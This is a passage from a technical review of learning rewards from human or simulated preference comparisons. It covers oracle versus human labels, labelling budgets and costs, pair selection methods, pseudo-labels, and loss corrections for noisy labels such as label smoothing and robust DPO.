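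The error rate also depends on segment length. If one robot earns 0.1 more than another at every step, Stoc errs on 7.6% of 25-step comparisons between them but only 0.7% of 50-step comparisons. Readers therefore can't tell from β alone how noisy the labels were, but they could if a report gave the share of labels that contradict the true reward.

Another solution is to choose the reward scale that gives a fixed average error rate. *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (2026) rescales its labelling reward until the average preference probability under the Bradley-Terry model is 0.9. A labeller that draws its answers from this model is then wrong about one time in ten, whatever the reward's original units, and still makes most of its errors on close pairs.

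### How oracle labels differ from human labels

Even a simulated labeller with a realistic error rate differs from a person in other ways. In *Non-Markovian Reward Modelling from Trajectory Labels via Interpretable Multiple Instance Learning*, Early, Bewley and colleagues (2022) studied rewards that depend on earlier events, such as a treasure that earns reward only if the agent has already collected a key. They trained on oracle labels and noted that human labelling differs in the form of the answer, the sparsity of labels and the noise in them.

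The form of a simulated labeller's answers matters because a program can provide information that people can't. Early and colleagues used an oracle that gave the exact return of each trajectory, which they described as highly informative and easy to learn from.

When Christiano and colleagues had their oracle report each segment's true return instead of comparing segments, their method worked much worse on the robotics tasks. They thought this was because the size of the rewards varied so much. In Atari, where they reduced each reward to little more than its sign, neither kind of feedback was consistently better.

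In *Weak Human Preference Supervision For Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Cao, Wong and Lin (2020) simulated a labeller that grades its preference between two clips from 0 to 1, where 1 means a complete preference for the left clip and 0.5 means a tie. The grade is meant to show how much better one clip is, but the algorithm calculates it from the winner's return alone. If returns typically run from 0 to 10, a left clip with a return of 9 gets a grade of 0.95 against a right clip with 8.9, while a left clip with 3 gets only 0.65 against a right clip with 0.

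A person grading the strength of a preference would probably do the reverse. The simulated grades also give the learner information about the winner's true return that a plain comparison would not. Agents trained on graded answers earned more reward than agents trained on plain comparisons, but some of that gain may come from this extra information and might not appear with human graders.

Human labels are sparse, covering only a small part of the data, because people's time is expensive. Simulated experiments can imitate this with a small preference budget, but they don't have to. Lee and colleagues allowed up to 20,000 comparisons per run on robot-arm tasks, which would take a person about 27 hours at the rate Ibarz and colleagues assumed.

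Early and colleagues tested only the third difference, noise, because adding noise was an established way to make oracle experiments more realistic. Their method's performance declined gradually as they added noise, which gave them some confidence that it would work with human labels. They left form and sparsity to future work, with tests with people to come after that.

### The case for and against relying on an oracle

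Early and colleagues defend oracle experiments as a way to test methods quantitatively and at scale, since experiments with people are costly. In their own study, the oracle also let them check whether the network had learned to track a hidden variable that the reward depended on, such as whether the agent had the key. If a person's judgement depends on mood or memory, researchers have no record of these to check against.

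Lee and colleagues accept that human labels are too slow for comparing many algorithms. But they object to testing only with perfect labels, as earlier work had mostly done, because people make many kinds of errors and an algorithm that does well with an oracle may fail when some answers are wrong. Their results support this, since the algorithms they tested often did poorly with the Mistake and Stoc labellers.

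Their labellers are still simulated, and they did not fit the settings to human data. They acknowledge that none of the labellers may match real human behaviour exactly, and suggest combining several kinds of error in one labeller. Later researchers have still widely adopted the design. *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics* (2026) adapts all five kinds of error to a setting where users judge one segment at a time, by comparing its score with a threshold instead of with another segment's score.

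In developing *RIME*, a method for learning from unreliable labels, Cheng, Xiong and colleagues (2024) began with the Mistake labeller because it had proved especially harmful. They expected that a solution to the hardest case could be adapted to easier ones. That may not hold for every kind of error. The Mistake labeller's errors are random, so they tend to cancel out as labels accumulate, but the Myopic labeller gives the same wrong answer every time it is given the same pair, so more labels reinforce the error.

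All six labellers also judge a segment by the reward collected within it, although Myopic weights the steps unevenly. People may use another standard. Suppose a task gives more reward the closer a robot is to a goal. A robot that starts beside the goal and wanders may collect more in two seconds than one that starts far away and heads straight for it. An oracle would then prefer the first clip, but a person may prefer the second because that robot behaves more sensibly.

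*Models of human preference for learning reward functions* tests this alternative with simulated labellers that judge a segment by its regret, meaning how far the behaviour falls short of the best available. In each test, the learner assumed the standard the labeller used. Learning from regret led to near-optimal behaviour in more of the test environments than learning from summed reward, at every dataset size and with or without noise. A labeller can therefore make no errors by its own standard and still give labels that are less useful for learning, though these tests don't establish which standard people use.

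## How many comparisons to ask for, when, and about which clips

Oracle labels take no human effort, but on a real task people would have to provide the labels. Researchers therefore limit the number of comparisons even when a program answers them, and they often judge the limit by how long a person would need to answer that many.

### What a label costs

The labellers hired by Christiano and colleagues took 3 to 5 seconds per comparison on average, so each run with human labels needed 30 minutes to 5 hours of their time. The team estimated that 5,000 labels would take about five hours and cost $36 at the US minimum wage. A day of training on a rented machine with one graphics processor cost about $25. They argued that further cuts in the number of labels would bring diminishing returns because labour already cost about as much as computing.

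Ibarz and colleagues assumed a rate of 750 labels an hour, or one every 4.8 seconds. They considered comparisons an inefficient way to get information from people, at only a few hundred bits per hour. A choice between two clips carries at most one bit, and less if the answer is predictable. They tested the full schedule of 6,800 labels, as well as a half, a quarter and a sixth as many.

Later budgets vary much more. Lee and colleagues allowed 500 to 2,000 comparisons on walking tasks from DeepMind Control, a collection of simulated robots, and 10,000 to 20,000 on robot-arm tasks from Meta-world. *Leveraging Sub-Optimal Data for Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (Muslimani and Taylor, 2025) sets a budget for each task, from 48 comparisons for swinging up a pole on a cart to 7,500 for using a hammer.

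Luu and colleagues report that offline studies, in which the agent learns from a fixed set of recorded behaviour, have mostly used up to 500 comparisons on D4RL and up to 10,000 on Meta-world. Their own method used 10 comparisons.

The table converts these budgets into hours of human work at 750 labels an hour:

| Experiments | Comparisons per run | Hours for one run | Hours for ten runs |
|---|---|---|---|
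| Christiano and colleagues, robotics | 350, 700, 1,400 | 0.5, 0.9, 1.9 | 5, 9, 19 |
| Christiano and colleagues, Atari | 3,300, 5,500 | 4.4, 7.3 | 44, 73 |
| Ibarz and colleagues, Atari | 1,133, 1,700, 3,400, 6,800 | 1.5, 2.3, 4.5, 9.1 | 15, 23, 45, 91 |
| Lee and colleagues, DeepMind Control | 500, 1,000, 2,000 | 0.7, 1.3, 2.7 | 7, 13, 27 |
| Lee and colleagues, Meta-world | 10,000, 20,000 | 13, 27 | 133, 267 |
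| Muslimani and Taylor, 2025 | 48 to 7,500 | 0.06 to 10 | 0.6 to 100 |
| Offline studies, D4RL | up to 500 | up to 0.7 | up to 0.7 |
| Offline studies, Meta-world | up to 10,000 | up to 13 | up to 13 |
| Luu and colleagues, 2026 | 10 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

The figures in the last three rows don't grow with the number of runs because the clips are fixed, so one set of labels can serve every run.

The text of the 2017 paper gives 350, 700 and 1,400 oracle labels for both Atari and robotics. The Atari figures look like a copying error, because the same paragraph discusses Atari results with 3,300 labels. Ibarz and colleagues, three of whom also worked on the 2017 paper, list its Atari budgets as 3,300 and 5,500 labels.

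Ten runs at the largest budget would take 200,000 labels, or 267 hours of labelling. That is almost seven working weeks and would cost about $1,900 at the wage assumed in 2017. This would cover only one algorithm on one task with one labeller per comparison, whereas Lee and colleagues tested two algorithms on four tasks with six simulated labellers. Asking several people about each pair would multiply the cost further. This estimate also treats a human label as being as useful as an oracle label, which often wasn't true in the 2017 experiments.

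Human labelling also slows an experiment down. In the human runs of Ibarz and colleagues, people gave labels about every six hours, after roughly every 12 of the 500 training rounds. A run therefore lasts about 250 hours, although the labelling takes only nine. Delays like these may be one reason why human tests are uncommon. Muslimani and Taylor surveyed 45 preference-learning studies from 2012 to 2024 and found that fewer than half had tested their algorithms with people other than the authors.

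### Why estimates of labelling time differ

According to the conference slides for *PRIMT* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), a method that replaces human labellers with AI models, 10,000 comparisons take about 84 hours. That is 30 seconds per comparison, six times the 2018 estimate, which would give a total of 13 hours. The slides don't break the figure down, but other studies suggest several reasons for such a gap.

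Reports of labelling time differ in what they include. The 3 to 5 seconds reported in 2017 are response times, which exclude the five minutes that labellers spent playing each Atari game beforehand and the waits when the server ran out of clips. Muslimani and Taylor report whole sessions of 1 to 1.5 hours, including a consent form, instructions, example videos and a practice round. Participants gave 40 or 48 preferences for each of two algorithms, so each comparison took roughly 40 to 70 seconds of session time.

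The interface also affects how long each answer takes. The 2017 labellers answered with the arrow keys and had a simple rule for each robot, such as preferring the clip in which it moved further to the right. In the 2025 study, participants watched the two clips one after the other and could replay them freely. Each clip lasted about two seconds, so replaying both once would add about as much time as a 2017 labeller took to answer.

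Comparing text takes longer still. Someone who reads 240 words a minute needs two and a half minutes to read two 300-word answers once, so 750 comparisons would take 31 hours instead of one.

### What a larger budget buys

On the simulated robots of 2017, 700 oracle labels were nearly enough to match training on the true reward, and doubling the number brought a small further gain. The Atari results are less regular. Ibarz and colleagues list approximate scores for six games, without human demonstrations, next to those from 2017:

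| Game | 2017, 3,300 labels | 2017, 5,500 labels | 2018, 3,400 labels | 2018, 6,800 labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beamrider | 10,000 | 10,000 | 4,000 | 3,000 |
| Breakout | 20 | 20 | 40 | 100 |
| Enduro | 0 | 0 | 1,400 | 1,600 |
| Pong | 20 | 20 | 19 | 19 |
| Q*bert | 5,000 | 13,000 | 7,800 | 5,800 |
| Seaquest | 800 | 1,200 | 800 | 1,000 |

Doubling the 2018 budget raised the score in three games, left Pong unchanged and lowered the score in Beamrider and Q*bert. With only three runs per setting, some of these differences may be due to chance. Changing the reinforcement learning algorithm between 2017 and 2018 often made a bigger difference than changing the budget. In Enduro, the 2017 algorithm rarely passed other cars through random exploration, so it had little good driving to learn from.

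The same limit appears in two games that are hard to explore, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, where agents made no progress from comparisons alone, whatever the budget. More labels helped in both games once the agents could also learn from recordings of human play. A labeller can only compare behaviour the agent has already shown, so extra comparisons help little until the agent does something worth preferring.

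### Spacing the comparisons over training

The first comparisons in the 2017 experiments used clips from an untrained policy. On the robotics tasks, these made up a quarter of the budget, or 175 of 700 comparisons. In Atari there were 500, and the reward network trained on them for 200 epochs before the agent began to learn. Christiano and colleagues did this to reduce the risk that an agent following an untrained reward would get permanently stuck in a bad policy.

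After this first batch, they asked for labels at a rate that fell as training went on. If T is the number of time steps so far, the rate was proportional to

2,000,000 / (T + 2,000,000) for robotics

5,000,000 / (T + 5,000,000) for Atari

The labeling rate for the robotics tasks therefore falls to half its initial value after two million steps and to a third after four million. The early labels quickly give the agent a usable reward, and the later ones correct it as the agent reaches new situations.

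The full 2018 schedule used the Atari formula for the 6,300 labels after the initial 500. The formula gives about 53 labels per 100,000 steps at the start and 5 at the end. Half of the 6,300 would arrive within the first 12 million of the 50 million steps.

New labels can also have too little influence on training as old ones accumulate. In Atari, Christiano and colleagues therefore trained the reward network on only the latest 3,000 labels. By the end of a run with 5,500 labels, the network was no longer training on the first 2,500.

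People don't keep to such schedules exactly. The 2017 labellers worked at uneven rates, and the team suspected that this concentrated the labels on a narrow range of situations. They attributed the Hopper robot's irregular progress to one labeller who departed from the schedule.

Lee and colleagues tested the schedule using the oracle, with ten runs per setting. They compared equal batches throughout training with batches that shrank roughly in proportion to T/(t + T) and batches that grew in proportion to (T + t)/T. Here t is the current step and T is a constant, which they give as the episode length. With the total held fixed, the shrinking schedule doubled the first batch and the growing schedule halved it. Neither brought a big gain in most tasks, and they judged both less effective than equal batches.

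This result may not hold for the earlier experiments. The 2018 labelling rate fell by a factor of eleven over a run, a much larger change than doubling or halving the first batch. Lee and colleagues' agents also explored on their own before the first comparison. Their early clips were therefore probably more varied than an untrained policy's, so the timing of the early labels may have mattered less.

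Timing matters far more when all the labels come at the start of training. Christiano and colleagues tested this with oracle labels, using 700 for the robots and 5,000 for Atari, and the agents performed poorly. The endless Pong rallies described earlier came from this test.

Offline studies also collect all their labels in advance, yet many of them train good agents. Their agents have two advantages over one that starts from nothing. The recordings often already contain competent behaviour, and many offline algorithms discourage the agent from straying far from what was recorded.

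### How long the clips should be

To test whether clips helped, Christiano and colleagues replaced the robots' 1.5-second clips with single time steps, keeping the number of oracle labels at 700. The results changed a great deal, and they concluded that single steps would require significantly more comparisons to match the original performance. They didn't run this test in Atari because the reward network there needs several consecutive frames.

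In general, they found longer clips more helpful per clip but less helpful per frame. A comparison of long clips covers many steps at once but gives the network information only about the sum of their rewards, so it is harder to work out which step led to the preference.

The best clip length also depends on how long labellers take to answer. With very short clips, they needed a while just to understand the situation, so cutting a clip further saved little time. With longer clips, the time per answer grew roughly in proportion to the length. Christiano and colleagues tried to use the shortest clips for which this held. Their Atari clips lasted 1.7 seconds and their robotics clips lasted 15 to 60 steps, depending on the task.

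Single frames are no harder for an oracle to compare than long clips, so the experiment with single steps measured only the loss of information. People would probably have done worse. The team found that Atari clips were often easier to compare than single frames because the clips gave more context.

Some earlier researchers used comparisons of whole episodes. Because Christiano and colleagues used short clips, they collected about a hundred times as many comparisons as those studies with less than ten times as much human time.

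### Choosing pairs by disagreement

An agent produces far more clips than anyone can label, so the choice of pairs could matter as much as their number. Christiano and colleagues chose pairs on which several reward networks disagreed:

1. They trained three reward networks. Each learned from its own random sample of the stored comparisons, drawn with replacement, so that some comparisons appeared more than once and others not at all.
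2. They drew ten times as many candidate pairs as the labeller would see.
3. Each network predicted the probability that the labeller would prefer clip A.
4. They calculated the variance of the three predictions for each pair and sent the labeller the pairs with the highest variance.

Three invented pairs show what this selects:

| Pair | Network 1 | Network 2 | Network 3 | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
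| Networks contradict each other | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.107 |
| Networks all expect a toss-up | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Networks all expect A to win | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.0004 |

The labeller would see the pair on which the networks' predictions contradict each other, because whichever answer the labeller gives, at least one network was badly wrong. The pair that all three networks predict to be a toss-up has no variance across their predictions, although a single network would rate it as highly uncertain.

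Christiano and colleagues called choosing comparisons by disagreement among reward networks a crude approximation. Ideally, they would have chosen each comparison by the expected value of its answer. On some tasks, agents did better when the pairs were picked at random. A year later, Ibarz and colleagues found that choosing by disagreement worked no better than choosing at random and slowed the updates to the reward network, so they trained a single network on randomly chosen pairs.

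Lee and colleagues got a more favourable result on Quadruped, a task in which a four-legged robot learns to walk. They compared random choice with several alternatives:

- **Disagreement** uses the variance between three networks, as in 2017.
- **Entropy** uses one network and picks the pairs whose predicted probability is closest to 0.5.
- **Coverage** picks pairs that differ as much as possible from one another.
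- **Hybrid methods** make a shortlist by disagreement or entropy and then choose from it by coverage.

Choosing pairs by disagreement or entropy led to the highest returns, while choosing them by coverage did no better than random choice and took longer to compute. Among the agents compared, those using disagreement or entropy also received more tie labels when the simulated labeller could call ties, but they still did better than those that received more clear preferences. Lee and colleagues suggested that the reward network learns a lot from uncertain pairs even when the answer is a tie.

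The three studies used different tasks and learning algorithms, so it is hard to say why they disagree. One possible reason is where the clips came from. Lee and colleagues chose from everything the agent had done so far, including its early free exploration, whereas Ibarz and colleagues chose from the latest round of training. A selection method can help more when the clips it chooses from are more varied.

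This kind of selection may also help less with human labels than with oracle labels, because pairs the network is uncertain about can also be hard for a person to judge. The earlier crowd-sourced experiment showed that an advantage with oracle labels can disappear with human ones. Practice still varies. Muslimani and Taylor, for example, chose pairs at random for DeepMind Control and by disagreement for Meta-world.

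### Newer ways of choosing pairs

Cercola, Capretti and Formentin (2025), in *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference*, estimate uncertainty with one reward network instead of several. After training the network, they use a Laplace approximation, which calculates how sharply the loss rises when the weights of the last layer change. If the loss hardly rises, many other weights would fit the answers almost as well, so the network's predictions are uncertain.

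The method first picks a promising candidate and then chooses a rival for it. A setting called α controls whether the rival is another strong candidate (α = 1) or the one that makes the result of the comparison most uncertain (α = 0). In 38 runs on a two-dimensional test function, an even mix (α = 0.5) needed the fewest comparisons to find the optimum.

On the same function, the method ended with 44% lower error than preferential Bayesian optimisation, an older technique that also chooses its comparisons. But the older technique was slow and completed only about 850 comparisons in the ten hours allowed. These tests don't show whether the new estimate of uncertainty chooses better pairs than disagreement between networks, or whether it helps an agent learn a task.

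Careful pairing has a clearer advantage when the items stay the same. Chouliaras and Chatzopoulos (2025), in *Maximizing the efficiency of human feedback in AI alignment*, simulated 100 items with hidden values and noisy comparisons, and measured how well different methods recovered the values. Their best method works like a Swiss chess tournament. After each round it pairs items whose next result is hardest to predict, using the product

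P(A over B) × P(B over A)

This product is highest, at 0.25, when both probabilities are 0.5. It falls to 0.09 when one item has a 90% chance of winning.

The tournament method needed fewer than 2,500 comparisons on average, while a Bradley-Terry model fitted to random pairs needed more than 17,500 to do better. The simulation contained no agent or reward network, though, and the same items could be paired with new opponents in round after round. In reinforcement learning the clips keep changing, and the network has to generalise to unlabelled clips. The 2017 experiments already chose pairs by disagreement, although Chouliaras and Chatzopoulos describe random pairing as unchallenged since then.

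### Making early comparisons worth asking

Clips from an untrained agent are often equally bad. Wang and colleagues point out that pairs of such clips lack differences relevant to the task, which makes it hard to get meaningful preferences. Several methods try to avoid wasting labels on these pairs.

One option is to let the agent explore before anyone labels anything. PEBBLE, one of the two algorithms that Lee and colleagues tested, begins with 10,000 steps in which the agent earns a reward for reaching unfamiliar states:

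exploration reward = log(distance from the current state to its k-th nearest neighbour among the states visited)

The reward is high when few earlier states are nearby, so the agent tries many kinds of movement and the first clips are more varied. Lee and colleagues used this phase for every agent in their main comparison, so their results don't show how many labels it saves.

Human demonstrations can serve the same purpose. Ibarz and colleagues trained the agent to imitate recorded play before the first comparison, which typically halved the human time needed to reach a given level of performance. They also created labels automatically by pairing each early clip of the agent with a clip from the demonstrations and marking the demonstration as better. The 500 initial comparisons contain 1,000 clips, so this added 1,000 labels without further human work.

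With scores normalised for each game, agents given demonstrations and automatic labels scored higher in their worst game at 3,400 labels than agents with neither scored in their median game at 6,800. Recording the demonstrations took from about 12 minutes of play for Breakout to 84 for Q*bert, and poor demonstrations could do harm. In Breakout, the human players never used the trick of tunnelling behind the wall of bricks, and labels favouring their play lowered the agent's score.

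Muslimani and Taylor first train the reward network on bad behaviour instead of good. They collect 50,000 steps from an agent that acts at random and label every step with the lowest possible reward. After the reward network has trained on these steps, the agent trains briefly on the same data so that its behaviour changes before the first comparison. This way the labeller doesn't spend time establishing that random behaviour is bad.

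They added this pre-training to four existing algorithms on nine tasks, with five runs per setting. It significantly improved the final result or the speed of learning in 23 of the 36 combinations and never made either significantly worse. Some results for PEBBLE show the size of the effect:

| Task | Comparisons | Without pre-training | With pre-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swinging up a pole on a cart | 48 | 226 | 534 |
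| Two-legged walking | 100 | 174 | 490 |
| Running | 200 | 583 | 705 |
| Four-legged walking | 500 | 350 | 753 |
| Using a hammer | 7,500 | 10% success | 66% success |

The gain in final return on the running task was not statistically significant. The standard algorithms had access to the same random data, so the gains came from how the new method used it. In a study with 16 people, the pre-trained version also did better on two simple pole-balancing tasks.

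The method depends on the random behaviour being bad. On the four-legged task, some random steps had a true reward of almost 1, though the method labelled them 0. When Muslimani and Taylor deliberately used data from a fully trained agent, the method failed.

### Extending a few labels to many clips

A small set of labels can also be used to guess the labels of other pairs. These guesses are called pseudo-labels. An algorithm called SURF takes them from the reward network itself, using its high-confidence predictions on unlabelled pairs as new training labels. But a network trained on very few labels can make wrong predictions with high confidence, and training on those predictions reinforces the mistakes.

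Luu and colleagues tested SURF with ten labelled pairs. It raised the average success rate on four Meta-world tasks from 31% to 51%, but lowered the score on a set of recordings of the Hopper robot from 36.5 to 9.3.

Their own method compares the clips by appearance instead. It has three steps:

1. A neural network trained on videos of everyday human activities turns each clip into a list of numbers, so that similar movements get similar numbers.
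2. A technique called optimal transport matches the unlabelled clips to the labelled ones at the lowest total distance. A clip can be matched partly to one labelled clip and partly to another.
3. Each unlabelled pair inherits the preference of the labelled pairs it resembles, and weak guesses are left out.

Suppose the labeller preferred clip A to clip B, and the algorithm must predict the preference between new clips C and D. The matching assigns weights of 0.4 to C with A and to D with B, and 0.1 to C with B and to D with A. The evidence that C is better is 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16, and the evidence that D is better is 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01. The difference, 0.15, is rescaled to give C a score of 0.6, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 gives no reason to prefer either clip.

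The method used 10 labelled pairs together with 10,000 unlabelled pairs on D4RL or 50,000 on Meta-world. The averages over four sets of recordings in each collection were:

| Training signal | D4RL score | Meta-world success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10 labels only | 65.3 | 31.0% |
| 10 labels plus pseudo-labels | 92.8 | 67.6% |
| 10 labels plus oracle labels for the other pairs | 92.4 | 73.1% |
| True reward | 93.6 | 71.0% |

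The 73.1% is the average of the four success rates in the paper, although the average printed there is 80.1%. On D4RL, the pseudo-labels worked as well as thousands of oracle labels. On Meta-world, they closed most of the gap. Without pseudo-labels, the same learning algorithm needed roughly 50 to 100 labels on D4RL and about 1,000 on Meta-world to match training on the true reward.

The D4RL figures suggest that some of the usual budgets are larger than those tasks require. But they come from recordings that already contain useful behaviour, so they are weak evidence of how many labels an agent would need if it had to discover that behaviour itself. Luu and colleagues used human labels for one of the Hopper sets because none of the methods worked with oracle labels, even large numbers of them.

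## Building an error rate into the preference model

A learner with only a few hundred labels has few correct ones to outweigh each wrong one. The harm a wrong label does depends partly on whether the preference model allows for that kind of mistake. The Bradley-Terry model allows for misjudgements on close pairs but accounts poorly for slips, such as a wrong key press, which can happen on any pair.

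If the learned returns of two segments differ by 10, the model gives the labeller only about a 1 in 22,000 chance of picking the segment with the lower return. A wrong label on that pair has a loss of 10.0, while a correct one has a loss near zero. When the gap is large, the loss for a wrong label is roughly equal to the gap. In the experiments of Lee and colleagues, each reward network produced values between −1 and 1 per step and the walking segments lasted 50 steps, so the gap could in principle reach 100.

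Training then narrows the gap, and because other clips contain similar moments, the slip changes their rewards too.

### The random-response assumption

Christiano and colleagues built an error rate into their 2017 preference model by assuming a 10% chance that the person answers uniformly at random. They reasoned that people make errors at some constant rate, which doesn't fall to zero even when the difference between the clips is extreme. Early experiments had suggested that this and several other changes helped, but the published tests did not isolate the effect of the error rate.

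Ibarz and colleagues wrote the assumption as a formula the following year. If P is the Bradley-Terry probability of preferring A, the corrected probability is

P_e = 0.9P + 0.05

The labeller follows the Bradley-Terry model 90% of the time and otherwise tosses a coin, which adds half of 10%.

The same formula describes a labeller with a fixed flip rate ε. Such a labeller can record a preference for A in two ways: by preferring A and recording it correctly, or by preferring B and recording it wrongly. The total probability is

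(1 − ε)P + ε(1 − P) = ε + (1 − 2ε)P

With ε = 0.05, this becomes 0.05 + 0.9P. A 10% chance of a random answer is the same as a 5% flip rate, since half of random answers are right by chance.

The two ways of stating an error rate are easy to confuse because *B-Pref* and the 2017 model both use the figure 10%. The Mistake labeller in *B-Pref* gives the wrong answer 10% of the time (ε = 0.1), which is equivalent to answering at random 20% of the time. The 2017 model assumes random answers only 10% of the time, so the Mistake labeller errs twice as often as that model assumes.

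### How the correction treats a wrong label

Suppose A's learned return is 10 higher than B's, and the labeller records B by mistake. The plain model gives B a probability of 0.000045, and the corrected model gives it 0.9 × 0.000045 + 0.05, or about 0.05. The loss falls from 10.0 to −ln 0.05, about 3.0, which is the most the corrected model can lose on any one label, however large the difference in returns.

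The gradient changes much more. In the plain model its size is almost 1 here, while in the corrected model it is

0.9 × P(A) × P(B) / P_e(B) = 0.9 × 0.99995 × 0.000045 / 0.05 ≈ 0.0008

so the slip has almost no effect on the reward network. At smaller gaps the two models differ less:

| Learned gap | Loss, plain | Loss, corrected | Gradient, plain | Gradient, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.31 | 1.23 | 0.73 | 0.61 |
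| 2 | 2.13 | 1.85 | 0.88 | 0.60 |
| 5 | 5.01 | 2.88 | 0.99 | 0.11 |
| 10 | 10.00 | 2.99 | 1.00 | 0.0008 |

The corrected gradient equals the plain gradient minus the probability that the labeller slipped. By Bayes' rule, if p is the plain model's probability for the recorded answer, the probability of a slip is

ε(1 − p) / (ε + (1 − 2ε)p)

When the learned returns of two segments differ by 2, a label favoring the lower-return segment has a 28% chance of being a mistake and otherwise reflects a genuine preference. When the returns differ by 10, the chance of a mistake is 99.9%.

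This calculation assumes that the learned reward is roughly right. If the network is wrong by 10 about a pair, a correct label looks like a slip and has the same tiny gradient. Correct labels on similar pairs also have tiny gradients, so the network may recover slowly. The correction therefore works best when other measures keep the network from becoming too confident early on.

### Label smoothing

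Label smoothing looks almost identical on paper, but it changes the label instead of the prediction:

smoothed label = 0.9y + 0.05

A preference for A, stored as (1, 0), becomes (0.95, 0.05). The network still makes a plain Bradley-Terry prediction, and the gradient is the difference between that prediction and the smoothed label. It reaches zero when

1 / (1 + e^(−gap)) = 0.95

which gives a gap of ln(0.95 / 0.05) = ln 19, or about 2.94. Every label that favours A pulls the gap towards this value, whether A is slightly better or vastly better. If the gap is already 10, even a correct label narrows it, with a gradient of 0.05.

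With smoothing, a wrong label at a gap of 10 gives A a target of 0.05, so the loss is 9.5 and the gradient is 0.95. The gradient would be 1.00 without smoothing and 0.0008 with the corrected prediction. Smoothing discourages the network from becoming very confident, but it hardly weakens the effect of a wrong label on a pair where the network is already confident.

Lee and colleagues tested label smoothing against the Mistake labeller. They replaced each label y with 0.9y + 0.05 and cited the 2017 and 2018 papers for this, although the 2018 formula applies these numbers to the prediction rather than the label. On the Walker task, with 500 labels and five runs per setting, smoothing produced only marginal gains, and they concluded that it was not effective against corrupted labels.

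The test is reasonable evidence that smoothing at this strength doesn't restore PEBBLE's performance on this task. It doesn't show whether the 2017 remedy would have worked, because the two methods treat slips on lopsided pairs very differently. The assumed error rate was also only half the labeller's actual rate. But if the learned gaps in these runs were mostly below 2, the 2017 remedy might not have done much better, since it reduces a slip's effect by less than a third at those gaps.

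The benchmark's main results leave the same question open. Lee and colleagues deliberately gave their learners no information about the labeller's errors, so both algorithms used the plain model. One of them was a re-implementation of the 2017 method without the random-response assumption, and it scored poorly with the Mistake labeller.

### Why β can't stand in for a flip rate

A lower rationality constant β also makes the model expect more mistakes, but mostly on close pairs. With β at about 0.29, which gives a 5% error rate at a gap of 10, the model expects 43% errors at a gap of 1 and only 0.3% at a gap of 20. *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* (2025) simulates the two kinds of error separately. Some tests use uniform noise, and others adjust the Bradley-Terry temperature, which acts like 1/β, so that flips occur mainly on close pairs.

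A learner can compensate for a wrong β much more easily than for a wrong flip rate, because the network can multiply all its rewards by a constant. For example, in *Context Matters*, Forsey-Smerek, Shah and Bobu (2025) taught a simulated robot arm how much weight to give features such as its distance from a stove, depending on how hot the stove is. Their simulated labeller answered with β = 20, but the learner treated β as unknown and fixed it at 1.

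If the true rewards of two states differ by 0.1, the labeller multiplies the difference by 20 and prefers the better state 88% of the time. The learner predicts 88% only when its own rewards differ by 2, so it learns a difference 20 times too large. The same factor applies to every pair, so the order of the states doesn't change. Forsey-Smerek and colleagues scored the learned rewards by how often they ranked two test states correctly, so the mismatch in scale couldn't lower the score directly.

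The mismatch could matter in other setups. A penalty on large rewards, or a network with bounded output, may keep the learner from reaching the scale the labels imply. The scale also matters if the learned reward is added to another reward of fixed size, such as a penalty for using energy.

Merk, Geles and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Acrobatic Flight from Preferences*, in effect let the steepness of the preference curve vary from pair to pair. They train several reward networks and treat each segment's return as a normal distribution, with a mean m and a standard deviation s taken from the networks' predictions. The chance of preferring A is then

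P(A over B) = Φ((m(A) − m(B)) / √(s(A)² + s(B)²))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. When the networks disagree, the prediction moves towards 0.5. An extra loss term keeps their disagreement near a target value, because otherwise they could become identical and the predictions almost certain.

This model allows for the learner's uncertainty but not for labeling mistakes. If the means differ by 2.5 and the combined standard deviation is 0.5, the probability of the opposite answer is about one in 3.5 million, so a mistaken label adds 15 to the loss, compared with 2.6 under the plain Bradley-Terry model. On a walking task with 1,000 oracle labels, the new model raised the best average return from 719 to 778, compared with 931 for training on the true reward. But the labels contained no errors, and the gain is uncertain because there were three runs and the new model's standard deviation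 was 66.

### Corrections for a known flip rate

Much of the recent work on flip rates comes from language models, where researchers often use direct preference optimisation (DPO). DPO trains the language model on the comparisons without a separate reward network. It treats a log-probability ratio as the reward of an answer:

implicit reward = β × ln(probability under the trained model / probability under the starting model)

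The difference between the implicit rewards of two answers goes into the same logistic formula as before. Here β controls how close the trained model stays to the starting model. The reward is part of the policy, so nobody can rescale it afterwards. If label noise shrinks the difference between the rewards, the model learns too little from the comparisons.

Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, analyse three ways to allow for a known flip rate. One is to put ε + (1 − 2ε)P into the loss, which is the 2017 remedy with an adjustable rate. To describe the other two, let L(A) be the plain loss when the label favours A, and L(B) the plain loss when it favours B. If the recorded label favours A, the losses are

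conservative DPO = (1 − ε)L(A) + εL(B)

robust DPO = [(1 − ε)L(A) − εL(B)] / (1 − 2ε)

Conservative DPO, which Eric Mitchell proposed in 2023, is label smoothing. Chowdhury and colleagues show that the conservative DPO loss is never smaller than the loss of the corrected prediction, so it can approximate that loss from above.

They designed robust DPO so that its average over random flips equals the plain loss on clean labels. For example, with a gap of 2 in favour of A and ε = 0.1, L(A) is 0.127 and L(B) is 2.127. A recorded preference for A has a robust loss of −0.123, and a recorded preference for B has one of 2.377. If A is the correct label, the average is

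0.9 × (−0.123) + 0.1 × 2.377 = 0.127

which is the loss the network would have had without flips.

The method achieves this without weakening wrong labels. The table gives the gradients at a gap of 10 with ε = 0.05:

| Loss | Wrong label | Right label |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | narrows the gap, 1.00 | widens it, 0.00005 |
| Corrected prediction | narrows it, 0.0008 | widens it, 0.00004 |
| Label smoothing, conservative DPO | narrows it, 0.95 | narrows it, 0.05 |
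| Robust DPO | narrows it, 1.056 | widens it, 0.056 |

A wrong label pushes the model harder under robust DPO than under the plain loss, but so does every correct label. At a flip rate of 5%, there are 19 correct labels for each wrong one, and their extra pushes add up to about 1.06, which cancels the wrong label's effect. The effects cancel only on average, so the method needs enough data.

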